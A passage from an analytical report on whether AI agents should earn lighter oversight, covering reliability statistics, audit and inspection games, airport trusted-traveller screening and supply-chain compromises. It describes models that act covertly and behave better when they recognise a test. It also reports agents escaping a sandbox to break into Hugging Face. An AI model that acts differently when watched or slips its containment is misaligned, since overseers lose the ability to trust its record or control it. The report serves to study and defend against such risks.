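This is the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate. An agent that fails more often than this has less than a 1 in 20 chance of completing n actions without a failure.

| Clean actions in a row | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 50 | about 6% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 2,000 | 0.15% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

An agent with a perfect score over AWS's window of 50 actions could therefore still fail about once in every 17 actions. To show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, the agent needs about 30,000 clean actions, which takes a month at 1,000 refunds a day. One failure raises the requirement to about 47,000 actions.

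Whether a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 is acceptable depends on how much each failure costs. At 1,000 refunds a day, that rate means one failure every ten days on average. The shop can easily absorb the loss if each failure is a mistaken $45 refund, but not if each one empties an account.

The n in the formula counts only actions that somebody has checked. If the accountant reviews a random 20 refunds in every 100, then 30,000 refunds give 6,000 checked cases and a limit of 0.05 per cent. If a promotion cuts her sample to 2 in every 100, the same 30,000 refunds give only 600 checked cases and a limit of 0.5 per cent. Lighter auditing therefore slows the collection of the evidence meant to justify it.

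### Software that must almost never fail

Engineers met the same problem when computers began to fly aircraft. Regulators wanted fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, argued that even if complex software met such a target, nobody could show this before it entered service.

They considered an observer who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for t₀ hours without failing. For this observer, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is

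t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 clean hours, the program has only an even chance of completing another 1,000. An even chance of a billion clean hours would require observing a billion clean hours first.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long testers would have to wait to see a failure in a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. With one copy running, the wait would average more than a million years. With 10,000 copies running at once, it would still average 114 years.

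The 3/n rule applies to miles driven as it does to refunds. Strigini (2021) cites a calculation by Kalra and Paddock of RAND, a US research institute. A self-driving car would have to drive 275 million miles without a death before we could be 95 per cent confident that it causes about one death or fewer per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

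A refund agent doesn't need to be as reliable as an aircraft, and some tests can run much faster than real work. The shop could replay 30,000 old letters to a copy of the agent in far less than a month. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agreed that cheaper computers had made very long tests feasible. But they warned that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the test set-up is sound and whether the program that marks the answers can recognise a wrong one. The shop would need reliable answers to all 30,000 letters to mark the agent against, and the clerk's old decisions may contain mistakes.

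### Evidence from outside the record

Supporters of earned trust can reply that nobody starts from complete ignorance. A shop may know how carefully the supplier built the agent and how the agent performed elsewhere. An assessor can use Bayesian statistics to combine such knowledge with the record, starting with a prior (how likely each failure rate seems beforehand) and updating it as results come in.

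Good prior evidence can shorten the test. If the shop's earlier knowledge were equivalent to 10,000 clean actions, the shop would be 63 per cent confident, before any testing, that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. To reach 95 per cent, it would need about 20,000 further clean actions instead of 30,000.

For extreme reliability targets, though, confidence has to come almost entirely from the prior. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples from 1993, the assessor wants an even chance of a million clean hours but will test for only a thousand. She has to believe more or less from the start that the system is that good. Littlewood and Strigini found few sound reasons for such strong beliefs about complex software. A good record for the development method helps only a little, because a method that has succeeded n times out of n has an estimated chance of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of succeeding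 again, which is 90 per cent after eight successes.

Doubt about the prior evidence can also outweigh the evidence itself. Strigini (2025) gives the example of a safety analysis that puts the chance of an accident at 1 in 10 million per mission. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the analysis is wrong, and the true risk in that case is 1 in 100, the overall risk is

0.9 × 0.0000001 + 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 0.001

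The 1 in 1,000 result comes almost entirely from doubt about the agent. A shop that is 90 per cent sure of its agent should therefore focus on the 10 per cent chance that it is wrong.

One solution is to design the surrounding system so that it doesn't need an almost perfect component. Littlewood and Strigini pointed to British guidelines for nuclear power, under which nobody could assume that safety-critical software failed less than once in 10,000 demands. Plants needed separate safety mechanisms to achieve a lower failure rate. For the refund agent, the short program that refuses any payment over $50 is such a mechanism, and it works however often the agent fails.

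### Failures that come in runs

The 3/n rule assumes that one failure doesn't make the next more likely. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, explain why software often violates this assumption. A first failure may corrupt the program's internal state, or conditions may become harder to handle, as when an aircraft flies into worsening weather. An agent could likewise handle every case correctly until it saves a false note in its memory, and then handle many cases wrongly because of it.

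In a companion paper, *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, the same researchers use a model with two numbers. The overall failure rate is x, and λ is the chance that the action after a failure also fails. The chance of n clean actions is then

(1 − x) × (1 − (1 − λ)x / (1 − x))ⁿ⁻¹

If λ equals x, failures are independent and the formula reduces to (1 − x)ⁿ. If λ is 0.9, failures come in runs of ten on average. An agent with a failure rate of 6 per cent then has a 69 per cent chance of completing 50 clean actions, compared with less than 5 per cent if its failures were independent. The upper limit on the failure rate after 50 clean actions rises from about 6 per cent to about 34 per cent.

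In the extreme case, λ is 1 and the chance of a clean run is 1 − x, regardless of the run's length. An agent with a 6 per cent failure rate would then have a 94 per cent chance of a clean record whether it took 50 actions or 50,000, so watching it for longer would provide no further evidence.

Nobody knows λ for a new agent, so Salako and Zhao calculated the lowest confidence consistent with an assessor's beliefs. They considered a hypothetical assessor who saw a 5 per cent chance that test results were positively correlated, meaning that successes and failures tended to cluster. As clean results accumulated, this worst-case confidence rose, peaked and then fell towards zero. When they assumed that results were independent, confidence kept rising towards certainty.

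More good results could reduce confidence, because a very long perfect run may have a bad explanation, such as tests that are too easy or a clerk who approves everything unread. This fall in confidence is the worst case that the assessor's beliefs allow, not a prediction, and it disappears if she can rule out positive correlation. She would learn more by checking whether the clerk is paying attention than by collecting another 10,000 approvals.

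### When the agent or its work changes

Under the factory standard, a refund agent with a new model or prompt is a new production process, so its record should start again. Littlewood and Strigini saw a similar difficulty with repairs to ordinary software. A repair can introduce a new fault, and they saw no way to become highly confident that it hadn't except by running the program for a long time again.

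But discarding the whole record after every change would be wasteful. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, calculated how much of the record an assessor can keep in one favourable case. Their example is a self-driving car that has operated in a city in winter and will now operate in summer, when dangerous conditions are rarer. The assessor is 90 per cent confident that the car is at least as safe in summer as in winter. She is also 80 per cent confident in advance that its failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000 traffic scenarios in either season.

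The researchers then calculated the lowest justified confidence that the summer failure rate is no worse than 1 in 1,000. With 200 clean summer scenarios and no winter record, it was 84.4 per cent. Adding 1,000 clean winter scenarios raised it to about 89.9 per cent. About 120 more clean summer scenarios would have raised it by the same amount, and further winter driving added less and less.

The car itself stayed the same, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work. Their example resembles a refund agent that starts serving customers in a second country, and even that change removes most of the record's value. A new model is a bigger change. Unless the shop has good reason to think the new model is at least as safe as the old one, it has no basis for carrying over even an eighth of the record.

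### Easy cases and large payments

Even an unchanged agent's failure rate depends on the work it is doing. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a program's reliability depends on its environment, and that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another. If an agent has made 10,000 refunds of $45 without a failure, that is strong evidence about how it handles small refunds. If it has handled only three payments of $5,000, also without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate for those payments is still 63 per cent.

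Small and large payments may test different abilities. A $45 claim about a broken lamp usually needs only a quick look at the order, while a $5,000 claim may involve a forged invoice and a persuasive letter. A thief also chooses which letters to send, so the agent's average failure rate on ordinary letters is weak evidence of how often it would fail on the thief's letters.

People exploited this gap long before AI agents. In *The Beta Reputation System*, Jøsang and Ismail (2002) describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for about $136,000. Two of them had good ratings, built through honest sales and by praising each other. The buyer became suspicious just before paying. Jøsang and Ismail conclude that a reputation is an asset that its owner can "cash in" with one large fraud.

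They suggest weighting each rating by the value of the transaction, so that many trivial sales can't overwhelm the result. A shop could likewise count a $5,000 payment more heavily than a $45 refund. Keeping separate records for the two would be safer still, because no number of small refunds could then substitute for a record of handling large payments.

### Copies of one model

A shop with 100 copies of the same agent can collect 30,000 clean actions in a few hours. If the letters vary enough, the pooled record is useful evidence about the average failure rate. But the copies share any weakness in the model, so a letter that fools one will probably fool the others. At the same average rate, the shop can make one bad payment every few days or 100 on the same afternoon.

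Shared weaknesses also make a second copy less useful as a reviewer. If two reviewers each miss 1 harmful payment in 100 and their mistakes are independent, together they will miss only 1 in 10,000. If they always miss the same payments, together they will still miss 1 in 100.

Engineers had hoped to avoid this by having separate teams write different versions of a program. Littlewood and Strigini reported that such versions were more reliable together than alone, but much less so than if they had failed independently. The teams sometimes made similar errors. Even when they don't, some inputs are harder than others, so a version is more likely to fail on an input if the other has failed on it. An unusually clever letter would probably be hard for two different AI models, and two copies of one model have even less protection.

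### Agents that recognise a test

An AI model can sometimes recognise that it is being tested. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Apollo Research and OpenAI placed models in situations that tempted them to act covertly, for example by breaking a rule and hiding it. Training against this behaviour cut the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test, and the researchers found evidence that this awareness itself made covert actions less common.

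The training may still have helped a great deal. But the 0.4 per cent combines cases in which a model recognised the test with cases in which it didn't, and only the latter resemble ordinary work. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 5 per cent of the cases it takes to be real and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises nine tests in ten, its measured failure rate will be 0.5 per cent, a tenth of the rate in real work. It would also have a better than one-in-five chance of passing 300 tests without a failure.

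Real refunds lack some of the signs that give away an artificial test. But if the agent can tell when a clerk will review its work, good conduct under review is still poor evidence of how it will behave once the clerk stops reviewing it.

### How slowly a score falls

Even if a record was good evidence when the agent earned its tier, the score has to fall quickly once the agent changes. Jøsang and Ismail's method is a common way to turn a record into a score. With r good actions and s bad ones, the expected chance that the next action will be good is

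(r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

An agent with no record starts at 0.5. After n actions, none of them bad, it reaches (n + 1)/(n + 2), the same formula that Littlewood and Strigini applied to development methods.

If the refund agent performs 200 good actions and then fails 10 times, its score is 201/212, or about 0.95. Someone who saw only the score would think the agent was doing well, although its last 10 actions all failed. The longer the good record, the less the same failures lower the score. After 2,000 good actions, 10 failures would leave it above 0.99.

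The formula works as its designers intended, but it assumes that the agent doesn't change. As ElSalamouny (2009) explains, this kind of model assigns each agent a fixed probability of success and estimates that probability from the agent's history. It therefore treats 10 failures in 210 actions as the same evidence whether they were scattered at random or all came at the end. But the order matters more than the total to someone checking whether an agent has been compromised.

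Jøsang and Ismail therefore add a forgetting factor, a number below 1. Before adding each new result, the system multiplies the old totals of good and bad actions by this factor, so older results gradually lose weight. The table compares a factor of 0.98 with the original formula and with a plain average over the last 50 actions, in which a success scores 100 and a complete failure scores 0.

| Failures in a row after 200 good actions | No forgetting | Forgetting factor 0.98 | Average of last 50 |
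|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.995 | 0.98 | 100 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 98 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 90 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 80 |

Forgetting makes the score fall faster after failures, but still slowly compared with how quickly a thief can act. The score takes 34 failures in a row to fall below 0.5, compared with more than 200 under the original formula.

The last column shows how an AWS-style composite would behave. An agent with a perfect window drops out of the top tier, which starts at 91, only after five complete failures. If each failure were a fraudulent payment of $5,000, the shop would have lost $25,000 by then. An action that fails only on accuracy, which carries a quarter of the weight, lowers the composite by half a point. The agent could make 17 such mistakes in 50 actions and keep its tier.

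The lag matters little when AWS's immediate demotion applies, and most when the system doesn't recognise the failures as safety problems. A convincing but false complaint may cause that kind of failure by leading the agent to issue a refund it shouldn't, and if nobody discovers the mistake, the score won't fall at all.

A shop can shorten the memory to make the score react faster, but it then loses evidence of long-term reliability. With a factor of 0.98, the total weight of past actions cannot exceed 50, however long the agent has worked. By the 3/n rule, an agent with 50 clean actions could still have a failure rate as high as about 6 per cent. A shop that wants both fast reaction and evidence of long-term reliability needs a long record to estimate the ordinary failure rate and a separate alarm for sudden change.

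### What records do reveal

Records are still a good way to detect agents that are simply unreliable, and unreliability is probably the most common problem with new agents. The table gives the chance that an agent with a given failure rate will show no failures, assuming its actions are independent and someone checks every one.

| True failure rate | No failures in 50 actions | In 300 | In 3,000 |
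|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | almost nil | almost nil |
| 1% | 61% | 5% | almost nil |
| 0.1% | 95% | 74% | 5% |
| 0.01% | 99.5% | 97% | 74% |

Checking 50 refunds will almost certainly expose an agent that mishandles one in ten, and checking a few thousand will expose most agents that fail once in 1,000. A month on probation can therefore save a shop a lot of money, even though it provides almost no evidence about the risk of a rare takeover.

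A clean record is also more useful for predicting the near future than for promising permanent reliability. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, an agent with 28,000 clean refunds has about a 97 per cent chance of completing the next 1,000 without a failure. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) build on this idea by proposing to introduce a new type of system on a small scale, which limits the early risk, and to use its safe operation as evidence for each extension. By the same reasoning, the shop could begin with 100 refunds a day and expand to 1,000 after a clean month.

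Strigini likewise thinks that safe operation without surprises should reassure people, but only if it happens "under strict monitoring". The shop meets that condition if it uses the record to allow more small refunds while still checking a good sample of them, but not if it responds to a clean month by leaving the next one unchecked.

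## Whether lighter checks draw attackers to the trusted tier

Estimating an agent's failure rate from its clean record assumes that the shop's checks don't affect that rate. This is reasonable for a supplier's faulty update, which damages every agent that runs it, however closely the shop watches them. But a thief can find out which agents the shop checks least and target those. The best way to divide a limited number of checks among the tiers depends on whether the shop is worried about faulty updates or thieves.

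### Random checks when the risk stays put

Suppose the shop runs 100 agents and knows that exactly one is compromised. Ten are suspect, perhaps because they are new, and each has a 5 per cent chance of being the compromised one. The other 90 are trusted and share the remaining 50 per cent, or about 0.56 per cent each. The shop checks one agent at a time, chosen at random, and keeps no record of which it has already checked.

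Press (2009) showed in *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors* that checking suspects in proportion to their likelihood of guilt finds the culprit no faster than checking everyone equally often. If a suspect agent is nine times as likely to be the culprit as a trusted one, then checking it nine times as often brings no gain over ignoring the suspicion. Press was writing about airport screening, where officers may pick out the same innocent traveller repeatedly.

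Let pᵢ be the chance that agent i is the culprit, and qᵢ the share of checks that go to it. If agent i is the culprit, each check finds it with probability qᵢ, so the search takes 1/qᵢ checks on average. Weighting by the chance that each agent is the culprit gives

expected checks = p₁/q₁ + p₂/q₂ + … + p₁₀₀/q₁₀₀

If the shop checks everyone equally, each qᵢ is 1/100 and the sum is 100. If it checks in proportion to suspicion, each qᵢ equals pᵢ, so every term is 1 and the sum is again 100.

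The best split lies between these. Moving a small share of the checks to agent i shortens the expected search by pᵢ/qᵢ² per unit moved. The shop gains by shifting checks from agents with smaller reductions to agents with larger ones until the reductions are equal, which happens when qᵢ² is proportional to pᵢ. Each agent's share of the checks should therefore be proportional to the square root of its suspicion, which makes the expected number of checks (√p₁ + √p₂ + … + √p₁₀₀)².

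Since the square root of nine is three, the shop should check a suspect agent three times as often as a trusted one.

| Rule | Share of checks spent on the 10 suspect agents | Average search if the culprit is suspect | Average search if the culprit is trusted | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 10% | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Proportional to suspicion | 50% | 20 | 180 | 100 |
| Square root of suspicion | 25% | 40 | 120 | 80 |

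The proportional rule does very well when the culprit is one of the suspects, but very badly otherwise. Press explains that the rule wastes effort by rechecking the same suspicious but innocent people.

The square-root rule gives supporters of earned trust part of what they want, because each trusted agent gets fewer checks. But as a group, trusted agents still get three-quarters of the checks. If the shop stopped checking the trusted tier, it would have a 50 per cent chance of never finding the culprit.

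### When the square-root rule applies

A shop that can keep a list of the agents it has checked can search faster. *Information Weighted Sampling for Detecting Rare Items in Finite Populations* (Hoogstrate and Klaassen, 2013) compares 16 versions of the search. If the checker can choose the order and every check is reliable, the quickest method is to check each individual once, starting with the most suspicious. For the 100 agents, that takes an average of 30.5 checks instead of 80. The shop controls its own agents, so it can easily do this in a one-off search. But the list goes out of date, because an agent that passed on Monday may be compromised on Tuesday, so routine checking is closer to a search without a list.

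Checks can also miss a compromise. If a check of agent i detects a compromise with probability sᵢ, the best share of checks for that agent is proportional to √(pᵢ/sᵢ). The shop should therefore check an agent more often if its compromise is harder to detect. If a check always detected a compromised suspect agent but detected a compromised trusted one only a quarter of the time, the shop should check a suspect agent just one and a half times as often as a trusted one.

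Hoogstrate and Klaassen add that individuals who pass the checkpoint more often should face a smaller chance of a check each time. If a shop makes ten checks a day on each of two equally suspect agents, it checks 1 per cent of refunds from the agent that issues 1,000 a day and 10 per cent from the agent that issues 100. A low rate per action therefore does not always mean that the shop is checking an agent less.

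The square-root rule minimises the average length of a search that continues until it succeeds. Hoogstrate and Klaassen report an objection from Meng and other researchers that the culprit may get away when the number of checks is limited, so the aim should instead be to minimise the chance of that. With only 20 random checks, the rule finds the compromised agent 28 per cent of the time, while making all 20 in the suspect tier finds it 44 per cent of the time.

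Both figures hold only if the culprit stays in the same tier. A thief who learned that the shop never checked its trusted agents would have good reason to use one, and the success rate of the 20 checks would then fall from 44 per cent to zero.

### The inspection game

Game theorists have studied this problem since the 1960s, when they began analysing how inspectors could verify arms-control agreements. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys the resulting models, which researchers have also applied to auditing, insurance and pollution. In these models, an inspector with limited resources faces someone who may want to break the rules. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) describes the inspector's main aim as deterring violations and, if that fails, detecting them as surely and as soon as possible.

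In the simplest version, an attacker gains G if the shop misses the attack and loses L if the shop catches it. If the shop checks a share c of the agent's actions and every check works, the attacker can expect

(1 − c) × G − c × L

An attack stops being worthwhile when this falls to zero, which requires

c ≥ G / (G + L)

The table assumes that L is 50.

| Value of the agent to an attacker (G) | Lowest check rate that deters |
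|---|---|
| 10 | 17% |
| 50 | 50% |
| 100 | 67% |
| 450 | 90% |

A promotion that raises an agent's value to an attacker from 10 to 100 should therefore come with four times as much checking. The attacker can expect to gain 75 from each attempt if the shop keeps the checking rate at 17 per cent, and 92.5 if it rewards the agent by cutting the rate to 5 per cent.

The agent's record does not appear in the formula. Supporters of earned trust could reply that a trusted agent may be harder to take over, and the model can allow for this. If a takeover costs the attacker 40 whether or not it succeeds, the checking rate needed to protect the agent worth 100 falls from 67 to 40 per cent. But 10,000 correct refunds are poor evidence that a takeover is expensive. Short-lived keys and tests with hostile letters are much better evidence, and an agent can have both on its first day.

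### When there are too few checks to go round

*Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) models an auditor who has several targets to protect and can't check them all. In its main example, a hospital audits its staff's access to patient records, and an employee decides which records, if any, to look at improperly. The hospital sets the probability of auditing each target and the size of the punishment, and the employee responds in whatever way benefits them most.

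They found that, in the best plan, the targets that receive any audits are usually all equally attractive to the attacker. The auditor skips any target that is less attractive than these even without audits.

For example, the shop might have one agent worth 10 to an attacker and another worth 100, with L still at 50. Deterring attacks on both would take check rates of 17 and 67 per cent, which add up to about 83 per cent, but the accountant has time for only 50 per cent.

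| Check rate for the agent worth 10 | Check rate for the agent worth 100 | Attacker's best expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10% | 85 |
| 25% | 25% | 62.5 |
| 0% | 50% | 25 |

The first row resembles a trust tier, with light checks on the more powerful agent, and leaves the attacker the most to gain. The accountant should put all her time into checking the agent worth 100. She should begin to check the other only if she could check more than 60 per cent of the first agent's work, because at 60 per cent the two are equally attractive to the attacker.

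This is nearly the opposite of the square-root rule, which would send more checks to each agent in the suspect tier. A shop faces both kinds of risk, so it can't rely on one rule alone. It might check the suspect tier more often when looking for faults, and separately set a minimum check rate for each agent based on what a thief could do with it.

An accountant also can't always do an engineer's checks. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) extends the model to several auditors who can each check only certain targets, such as a manager who reviews only her own staff. In the shop, the accountant can recognise a wrong refund but probably not an altered component, so cutting the accountant's work on a trusted agent does not free any capacity to inspect that agent's software.

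### Attackers with little to lose

The shop needs less checking when the penalty is higher. If L rose from 50 to 200, the shop could protect the agent worth 100 with a check rate of 33 per cent instead of 67. Blocki and colleagues point out that punishment has drawbacks too, since heavy fines can make a hospital a fearful and less productive place to work.

The greater difficulty with AI agents is that the shop may be unable to punish anyone. An employee who misuses patient records can lose her job, but a thief in another country who sends a hostile letter may lose only the time it took to write. If L is 1, the shop must check 99 per cent of the actions of an agent worth 100. Sampling then saves almost nothing, and the case for checking every large payment becomes very strong.

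The attacker may also be software. An agent that makes an honest mistake isn't weighing gains and losses, so no check rate will deter it. An agent pursuing its own goal might have something to lose, because a shutdown would end its chance of reaching that goal, but nobody knows how to measure L in that case.

Timing matters too. The formula assumes that a caught attacker ends up worse off by L overall. If the shop discovers the theft only after the money has gone, the thief keeps G and then faces whatever penalty the shop can impose. An audit deters this thief only if

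c ≥ G / penalty

With a penalty of 50, the shop needs to audit 20 per cent of an agent's work to deter a thief who stands to gain 10. If the thief stands to gain 100, even auditing everything is not enough, because the thief would still keep 50 after the penalty. This is a serious problem for AWS's top tier if the main human check there is an audit afterwards. Prior approval, or live monitoring that can stop the payment, prevents the thief from gaining anything.

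Imperfect checks raise every check rate the model requires. If a check catches only half of the attacks it examines, the shop has to double its check rate to 33 per cent for the agent worth 10. The agent worth 100 would need a rate of 133 per cent, which is impossible, so the shop has to improve the checks or lower that agent's payment limit. Research on auditing with imperfect checks is still incomplete, and *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) lists noisy or partial verification and richer penalties among the questions its model leaves open.

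If a shop could keep its tiers secret, a thief couldn't target the agents it checks lightly, and the problem would move back towards the one Press solved. But an outsider may learn the pattern by watching, and an insider may already know it. Blocki and colleagues therefore assume that the attacker knows the audit strategy, in line with the computer security rule that a defence should work even when everyone knows how it works. Avenhaus and colleagues show that an inspector can benefit from announcing a strategy and committing to it, since a check rate can't deter a violator who doesn't know about it. The shop can publish the rate as long as nobody can predict which payments it will check.

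There is some evidence that real attackers change their attacks in response to security. *Muslim Profiles Post 9/11* (Harcourt, 2006) describes cases in which stronger protection reduced one kind of terrorist attack while other kinds increased. These cases concern different kinds of target, so they do not show how quickly a thief would move from one refund agent to another.

### The case for trusted travellers

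Airports are the best-known example of lighter security checks. In October 2011 the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) introduced PreCheck, which lets passengers it considers low-risk keep their shoes on and leave laptops in their bags. TSA believed that most passengers posed little risk and wanted to spend more of its time on those who were high-risk or unknown, according to *Aviation Security* (2014) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

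Supporters argue that screening everyone heavily can be dangerous. The Illinois News Bureau quotes Jacobson, an aviation security researcher, as saying that treating every passenger as a high-risk threat costs too much and makes successful attacks more likely, because it misdirects effort.

In *Assessing the Security Benefits of a Trusted Traveler Program*, a working paper from the research institute RAND, Jackson, Chan and LaTourrette (2011) considered the objection that terrorists would apply to join. They concluded that a programme could improve security even if some of them got in. RAND's *Costs, Benefits, and Efficiency of Aviation Security Measures* (2012) states that for this to work, the agency must use the effort it saves to screen everyone else better, and many people must take part.

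A simple example shows why both conditions matter. Suppose screening catches 60 per cent of attackers, and detection is proportional to the effort spent on each passenger. The agency lowers detection to 40 per cent in the trusted tier, and one attacker in five joins that tier.

| Passengers in the trusted tier | Use of the saved effort | Detection for everyone else | Attackers caught overall |
|---|---|---|---|
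| None | n/a | 60% | 60% |
| Half | Better screening of the rest | 80% | 72% |
| One in ten | Better screening of the rest | 62% | 58% |
| Half | Kept as a financial saving | 60% | 56% |

Under these assumptions, the scheme improves security only if an attacker is less likely than an ordinary passenger to be in the trusted tier. If half of all passengers are in the tier, for example, the scheme helps only if fewer than half of attackers are. If the lighter checks attract more than half of attackers, the scheme makes security worse.

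RAND's result was theoretical because the government had not yet started such a programme, as ASIS's *RAND* (2011) noted. Schneier's *Security Analysis of TSA PreCheck* quotes a later model by Mark Stewart and John Mueller that covers all the layers of aviation security, including measures outside the checkpoint. They estimate that these layers together reduce the risk of a passenger bringing down an airliner with a bomb by at least 98 per cent. Lighter screening weakens only one of these layers, so its effect on the total may be small. A shop that monitors its refund agent less closely has similar protection if it keeps a firm payment limit.

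### What official reviews found

The growth of expedited screening put pressure on the rules for who could receive it. The number of passengers receiving it rose slowly at first, then by about 300 per cent in October 2013, when TSA expanded measures such as automated risk assessments of all passengers. TSA had also begun Managed Inclusion, which selected some passengers at the airport for expedited screening even though they had not qualified in advance. It combined random selection, officers who watched for suspicious behaviour, and either dog teams or explosives tests.

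GAO found that TSA had tested each of these layers separately but had never tested the whole process. TSA studied a revised version in 2016, and GAO accepted the study's design. GAO's public account does not give the results, so it does not show whether the lighter checks made flights less safe. GAO also reported that TSA expected expedited screening to save money in 2015. RAND's argument requires better screening of other passengers, and any savings TSA kept did not pay for that.

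*Allegation of Granting Expedited Screening through TSA Pre® Improperly* (2015), a report by the inspector general of TSA's parent department, the Department of Homeland Security, describes one failure that became public. A former member of a domestic terrorist group, with convictions for murder and offences involving explosives, received expedited screening. TSA would have rejected an application from this traveller, but the traveller never applied, because automated risk rules had assigned the lighter screening. An officer at the checkpoint recognised the traveller and told a supervisor, who said to take no further action.

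The inspector general wanted TSA to limit the tier to known members of trusted groups. TSA refused, arguing that the security agencies would have put the traveller on a watchlist if they had thought the risk was elevated. The inspector general replied that a passenger who is not on a watchlist is not necessarily low-risk.

TSA also gave a better answer, which was that it continued to use random and targeted checks in the trusted lanes. Passengers there still faced a metal detector and a chance of unpredictable extra screening, which is the recommended approach for a lightly checked tier in the inspection game. How well these checks deter attackers depends on how often they happen, which TSA did not disclose in its published reply.

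Inspector General John Roth (2015) told the Senate that TSA had rejected most of his office's 17 recommendations on PreCheck. By November 2015, however, TSA had tightened its rules in response to three of the office's audits. GAO reports that this reduced the number of people receiving expedited screening by 20 per cent. Officials still disagreed in 2022 about how TSA ran the PreCheck lanes. The inspector general supported TSA's account, while the Office of Special Counsel, which handles whistleblowers' complaints, called the way TSA ran them "gross mismanagement", according to Biometric Update's *Dueling memos over how TSA is operating PreCheck biometric travel program*.

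None of these reviews shows that attackers moved into the trusted lanes. Attacks on airliners are so rare that several years without one would be weak evidence either way. A shop that issues 1,000 refunds a day has a better chance of detecting such a move, because it can compare the fraud rate in each tier before and after it changes the checks. It would have to keep checking a random sample of refunds in the trusted tier to make that comparison.

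The airport precedent also covers only part of what AWS and the Cloud Security Alliance propose for agents. PreCheck passengers spend less time at the checkpoint but get no extra powers on the aircraft. Joining the tier therefore changes an attacker's chance of getting caught but not what they could gain. Promoting the refund agent from $50 payments to $500 payments increases the possible gain tenfold, and if the clerk stops checking at the same time, the agent also becomes easier for a thief to use.

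## How trusted components have been compromised

Attacks through trusted software are more common than attacks on airliners, and victims and investigators have often published the dates. Four of the cases below, from 2020 to 2025, involve software and integrations. In the other three, from 2026, AI agents broke into other organisations' systems during tests run by the agents' developers.

### Updates that customers had reason to trust

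SolarWinds, a US software company, sold a program called Orion that organisations used to manage their networks. Orion needed broad access to do this. Customers installed its updates because each carried SolarWinds' digital signature, which proves who issued a file. Intruders whom the US government later linked to Russian intelligence got into the system that assembled the updates and added their own code, which SolarWinds then signed along with the rest of the update.

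According to SolarWinds, the intruders were in its systems by September 2019, and the altered updates went out from March 2020. Up to 18,000 customers installed one. FireEye, a security company that used Orion, discovered the compromise in December 2020 while investigating a break-in at FireEye itself. Its staff had asked an employee about a second phone registered to his account, and he knew nothing about it.

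The signature check worked correctly, since SolarWinds had issued the updates itself. But the company did not notice that the finished program differed from the code its engineers had written, and customers did not notice that a program with access to their whole network had begun contacting unfamiliar servers.

XZ Utils is a small data-compression package that many Linux systems include. For years it depended largely on one volunteer. In 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending useful improvements. After about two years of good work, they gained the right to publish new versions. In February 2024 Jia Tan published a version containing a back door that could let an outsider into some machines.

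Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the back door about five weeks later while testing a database. Remote logins were using too much processor time and taking about half a second longer than usual, and he traced the delay to XZ Utils. He published his finding on 29 March, before the back door had spread much beyond test editions of Linux.

Jia Tan built a good reputation and then exploited it, like the eBay sellers in Jøsang and Ismail's example. A longer probation would have done little to stop someone prepared to behave well for two years. However, the project had hardly any scrutiny to reduce as trust grew. It needed a second person to examine each release, and few people were available to do it.

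### A chat agent's keys and an email tool

Drift is a chat agent that answers visitors on companies' websites. Its owner, Salesloft, stored tokens that gave Drift access to those companies' customer records in Salesforce without a new login each time. Mandiant, which Salesloft hired to investigate, found that intruders entered Salesloft's code repositories between March and June 2025 and later stole tokens from Drift's cloud systems.

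Google's threat researchers dated the resulting thefts from 8 August to at least 18 August, and estimated that they might have affected more than 700 organisations. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled the tokens on 20 August. Cloudflare, one of the affected customers, wrote that the two companies told it about the theft on 23 August. The public accounts explain the theft much better than they explain what first revealed it.

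Anyone who held the chat agent's tokens could read what Drift could read, even though the agent had not misbehaved. Zero trust is meant to contain this kind of theft.

The postmark-mcp package was an unofficial tool that let AI agents send email through Postmark, a delivery service. According to Koi Security, the first 15 versions worked properly, but the next one secretly sent a copy of every email to an outside address. Koi's scanner flagged the new version because its behaviour had changed, and the company published its findings on 25 September 2025.

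According to contemporary reports, the first upload was on 15 September and the malicious version followed on 17 September, so the tool's record of fifteen clean releases took only two days to build. A shop whose refund agent used the tool and accepted updates automatically would have started leaking its customers' correspondence without changing anything itself. To catch the change, the shop would have needed to review the tool again after each update.

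### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI was relying on the boundary around the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, not on any special trust they had earned. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack, in sandboxes (closed environments without direct internet access). They could reach Artifactory, a shared server that supplied software packages. According to OpenAI's technical report, many research workloads used the same credential for this server, and previously unknown flaws in the server gave the agents their main route out.

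OpenAI monitored the network and servers but not these agents' reasoning. For the test, it had also switched off safeguards, including its products' classifiers and automatic reviewers.

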